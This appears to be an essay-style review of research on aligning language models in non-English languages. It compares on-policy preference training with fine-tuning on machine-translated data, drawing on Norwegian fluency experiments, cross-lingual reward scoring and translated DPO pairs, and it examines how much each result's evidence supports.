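### A policy more fluent than its judge

Samuel and colleagues had native speakers compare fine-tuning on translations with on-policy training in Norwegian Bokmål. They started from NorMistral 11B, a version of Mistral Nemo trained further on Norwegian text, and first taught it to hold a conversation with one pass over 1,000 English examples.

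They trained two models from that checkpoint on a Norwegian translation of No Robots, a dataset of about 10,000 English prompts with human-written answers. The translation came from the model Tower-Plus-72B. One model learned to reproduce the translated answers. The other received only the translated prompts and wrote eight answers to each, and each answer was scored from 1 to 10. Training favored the answers that scored above the average of the eight.

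The judge was Mistral Nemo's own instruction-tuned version, which writes poor Norwegian. It used the original English answer as a reference and scored correctness, style, safety, reasoning and length. Its instructions did not mention fluency, but they included whether the text was easy to read and capped the score of answers written in English at 2. The judge may therefore have influenced the language somewhat, if only by keeping it Norwegian.

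Five native speakers, all master's students in language technology or computer science, then compared the two models and the judge. The 100 test prompts also came from native speakers. Each annotator read all 300 pairs of answers, which took 15 to 20 hours, and chose the more fluent answer or called a tie. They were instructed to ignore accuracy and look out for literal translations from English, such as *gjøre en forskjell* ("make a difference").

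| Comparison | Win rate of the first model |
|---|---|
| On-policy against fine-tuned on translations | 67.5% |
| On-policy against Mistral Nemo | 91.8% |
| Fine-tuned on translations against Mistral Nemo | 87.5% |

A tie counts as half a win, and about a third of the comparisons between the two Norwegian models were ties, so the on-policy model won roughly 51 of the 100 pairs and lost 16. That is too lopsided to be chance, but the fine-tuned model also wrote good Norwegian most of the time. Samuel and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to infrequent traces of translationese. One of their samples contains *på en natt i mai*, a literal translation of "on a night in May" with a preposition that Norwegian doesn't use here, while another, a description of Eurovision, sounds natural throughout.

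In the experiment, on-policy training preserved fluency better than supervised fine-tuning on translated answers. The comparison didn't include a model trained with DPO on translated pairs, so whether on-policy training also beats DPO remains untested there. The formulas predict the most harm from supervised fine-tuning, so a model trained using DPO without a likelihood term should be closer in fluency to the on-policy model than the fine-tuned model was. Norwegian would be convenient for testing this because Samuel and colleagues have released their training code and the annotations.

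They also cite concurrent work by Kunz, who found that fine-tuning on machine-translated Swedish quickly made a model less fluent. Swedish and Norwegian are closely related, so Kunz's result adds less evidence than a similar result in Korean would.

### Measuring fluency with a reward model

Samuel and colleagues built an automatic fluency scorer because they couldn't ask five people to read the output of every further experiment. The scorer is a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on two kinds of preference pairs. It learns about translationese and word choice from pairs in which a Norwegian sentence is preferred over its back-translation through English. It learns about grammar from pairs in which a corrected sentence from a language learner's essay is preferred over the original.

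The scorer agreed with the annotators' consensus in 85.5 percent of the cases where they preferred one answer. Individual annotators agreed with the consensus 83.2 percent of the time, leaving out ties. High agreement was easy to reach because two thirds of the pairs included an answer from Mistral Nemo, which lost nearly every time. A rule that always ranked the on-policy model first, the fine-tuned model second and Mistral Nemo last would have agreed with the consensus at least 86 percent of the time. The scorer wasn't given the name of the model that wrote each answer, so its scores must depend on something in the text. But the 85.5 percent is weak evidence of how well it separates two fairly fluent answers, which the later experiments require it to do.

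The scorer is built on NorMistral, like both of the models it compares. It may therefore favor text to which NorMistral assigns high probability, which is another reason for caution. On-policy training, unlike fine-tuning, penalized drift from the starting model, so the scorer could favor the on-policy model for staying close to NorMistral. The human annotators had no such reason to favor it.

On the scorer's scale of 0 to 100, the on-policy model averaged 92.2, the fine-tuned model 85.7 and Mistral Nemo 65.3. A later table lists Mistral Nemo at 67.0, which suggests that differences of a point or two may be noise.

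### Eight judges and a translated first stage

Samuel and colleagues repeated the on-policy training with eight different judges. The judges' own Norwegian scored between 39.0 for Qwen 2.5 14B and 84.2 for Llama 3.3 70B in fluency, but all eight policies scored between 92.1 and 94.2, and the one trained with Qwen 2.5 14B scored 93.1. The correlation between a judge's fluency and that of its policy was 0.067, but with only eight judges, that figure is compatible with a true correlation of 0.7 in either direction. The narrow range of the policies' scores is better evidence that a judge's fluency has little effect on its policy's fluency.

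The experiment measured only how the judges write Norwegian, and a judge that writes stilted Norwegian may not score it higher. Based on the formula for on-policy training, a preference for stilted text would probably have had little effect, because these policies rarely wrote stilted Norwegian for a judge to reward. All eight judges scored 86 to 92 percent on a Norwegian comprehension test and had an English reference answer to help them, so the result may not extend to a judge that can barely read the language it is scoring, such as Zulu.

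The policy also has to be fluent before the training starts. In a longer run, fluency rose early from 87.5 to around 93 and stayed there for tens of thousands of samples. The model could already write Norwegian, but its initial score was lower because it had just been trained on English conversations and sometimes answered in English. For a language with too little native text to produce a fluent base model, there would be less fluency to preserve.

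Even a small amount of translated text before the on-policy stage lowered the final score. When Samuel and colleagues machine-translated the 1,000 English conversations of the first stage, the final policy scored 91.0 instead of 94.2. This 3.2-point drop is larger than the range across the eight judges. Four passes over the English conversations also lowered the score, but only to 92.8. The formula may explain why the effect lasted. If the judge scores stilted and natural phrasing equally, on-policy training does not push the policy to drop a stilted phrase it has already learned.

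A better translator reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Samuel and colleagues fine-tuned the model on translations of No Robots by five systems:

| Translator | Parameters (billions) | Fluency after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tower-Plus | 72.7 | 85.7 |
| MADLAD-400 | 10.7 | 82.4 |
| NLLB-200 | 3.3 | 75.5 |
| Seed-X | 7.5 | 73.4 |
| OPUS | 0.1 | 68.2 |

The last score may be too low. The scorer learned to recognize bad Norwegian partly from OPUS back-translations, so it may be especially good at detecting text from that family of systems. Even without OPUS, the scores span 12.3 points, so a developer who fine-tunes on translations has good reason to pay for a strong translator.

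### Translating an answer in order to score it

On-policy methods rank the policy's own answers, but a developer may have only English preferences to base the ranking on. The developer could translate each answer into English and score the translation. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* compares this approach with two ways of scoring the original text.

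All three use the implicit reward of a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO on English pairs, minus a penalty for length. For a German answer, the first method computes the reward using the German prompt. The second, called the cross-lingual reward, uses the English prompt with an added instruction to answer in German. The third also uses the English prompt, but has a language model translate the answer into English first. The paper checked the scores against GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 pairs per language. These are averages over Spanish, Russian, German and French:

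| How the answer was scored | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Original answer, prompt in the same language | 56% |
| Original answer, English prompt (cross-lingual) | 65% |
| Answer translated into English, English prompt | 47% |
| Separate reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 62% |

The translation method's reported average of 52 percent includes English, where there was nothing to translate. Outside English, the method did no better than random guessing. The Chatbot Arena model learned from real users' comparisons in many languages, and its 3-point deficit against the cross-lingual reward could be due to chance. Each pair also consisted of the answers that the cross-lingual reward had selected as best and worst. If the paper tested the other methods on those same pairs, as it seems to have done, the comparison favors the cross-lingual reward.

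The training results support the same conclusion. The policy wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 translated prompts per language, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a preference pair. Unlike the cross-lingual reward, the translation method had made the policy worse in every language except English after one round.

The paper suggests that translation may distort the answers. An implicit reward probably works poorly on translated answers in any case, because it depends on the probability of the exact wording, and translation replaces that wording with the translator's. Two quite different German answers could end up in much the same English style. *Okapi* also translated answers into English to rank them, but it used ChatGPT's rankings instead of an implicit reward, so this result doesn't show that its labels were equally bad.

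The paper also tested Yang and colleagues' earlier method, which marks an answer translated from English as better than one written directly in the target language. The starting model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 12.3 percent. The earlier method raised it to 13.9 percent in its better round, while two rounds with the cross-lingual reward raised it to 18.2 percent. Both methods add a likelihood term, but the cross-lingual method applies it to answers the policy wrote directly in each language, so the policy isn't trained on translated wording. That should help fluency, but the paper measured general quality with GPT-4 and didn't test fluency separately.

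### Fine-tuning and DPO on the same prompts

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) explicitly make the cancellation argument that a loss based on the order of two answers should withstand translation noise better than one that aims at a single answer. They translated 20,000 English prompts and answers into six European languages. EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B then generated 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained only on English preferences scored them. For DPO, the chosen answer was the one with the highest score. The rejected answer was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average, so it was clearly worse but not always the worst.

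They compared this with fine-tuning on the translated answers and with fine-tuning on only the model's own highest-scoring answer. The table gives the average change over the six languages on EuroEval, a collection of language and knowledge tests, when each language had its own training run.

| Training | EuroLLM-9B | aya-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on translated answers | −3.6 | −5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own best answers | −0.9 | −6.1 |
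| DPO on the model's own answers | +0.9 | about 0 |

DPO did best with both models, but only the prompts in its preference pairs were translations. The comparison therefore can't show that DPO tolerates noise in translated answers.

The middle row helps separate the causes. For EuroLLM-9B, replacing translated answers with the model's own closed about 60 percent of the gap between fine-tuning and DPO. For aya-3B, the same change made results slightly worse, so translation can't be the main reason fine-tuning harmed that model. The main reason may be the learning rate, which was 40 times as high for fine-tuning as for DPO, although both rates came from a search for good settings.

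Zhang, Basirat and Elliott's most direct evidence comes from comparing translated prompts with English ones. DPO improved EuroLLM-9B's score by an average of 0.9 points with prompts and answers in the test language, and by 0.4 with English ones. The whole advantage comes from Italian, where the model gained 3.6 points with Italian data and lost 0.7 with English data. Over the other five languages, English training produced the larger average gain, 0.6 points compared with 0.3. Italian has only three test datasets in the main results, and its score fell by 1.3 points when the model trained on all languages together, so the Italian results are too erratic to support a conclusion about translation.

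The benefit of using the policy's own answers also looks small here. When EuroLLM-9B trained on all languages together, DPO on its own answers gained an average of 0.4 points across the seven languages, including English, compared with 0.2 for DPO on aya-3B's answers. aya-3B is a weaker model, so even this difference may reflect the quality of the answers rather than which model wrote them.

In open-ended writing, LLM judges preferred the DPO-trained EuroLLM-9B to the original model in every language. Its win rates ranged from 53.8 percent in Danish to 58.4 percent in Dutch with one judge, and from 51.1 to 56.9 percent with another. The researchers did no human evaluation, so it is unknown whether the Danish became more natural. The method is still attractive for a developer with no Danish preference data, because the policy doesn't have to imitate translated answers.

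### Ranking translations above English

*Language Chain in Alignment* proposes cross-lingual ranking preference optimization, which instead trains directly on translated answers. It uses gpt-5-chat's translations of UltraFeedback pairs alongside the English originals. For a Korean prompt, the model learns to rank four answers in this order: the chosen answer in Korean, the chosen answer in English, the rejected answer in Korean and the rejected answer in English. The loss is a weighted sum of DPO losses over the six possible pairs, plus a likelihood term on the Korean chosen answer.

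In the pair with two Korean answers, shared traces of translation can cancel as before. Four of the other pairs compare Korean text with English text, and in three of those the Korean text is preferred. Translationese then appears only in the preferred answer, so it doesn't cancel. These pairs are meant to teach the model to answer in the right language, but they also reward whatever kind of Korean the translator wrote. The likelihood term has the same effect.

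The table shows how often gpt-5-chat, now acting as judge, preferred the trained Llama-3-8B to a model with fine-tuning only.

| Language | Fine-tuning and DPO | Ranking method |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Indonesian | 60.4% | 68.4% |
| Korean | 66.0% | 68.8% |
| Swahili | 47.0% | 62.2% |
| Bengali | 36.9% | 55.7% |

Ordinary DPO on translated pairs helped in the first three languages but did harm in Swahili and Bengali. The study's two other base models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, showed the same pattern. The paper attributes the harm to unstable training in languages in which the models have very little ability. Poorer translations could also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

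None of the tests is well suited to detecting unnatural language. gpt-5-chat both translated the training data and judged the answers, so its judgments may have favored the style of its own translations. The two knowledge and comprehension tests compare the probabilities of multiple-choice options and involve no writing. The remaining test of output quality uses the same reward model as *CROCO*, which was trained on English preference data and may not penalize stilted Korean.

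The paper also counts as a success that the ranking method, unlike ordinary DPO, raised the probability of the translated chosen answers in held-out pairs. But gpt-5-chat translated those answers too, so a policy that became better at imitating gpt-5-chat's Korean would do better on this measure even if Korean readers found its output less natural.
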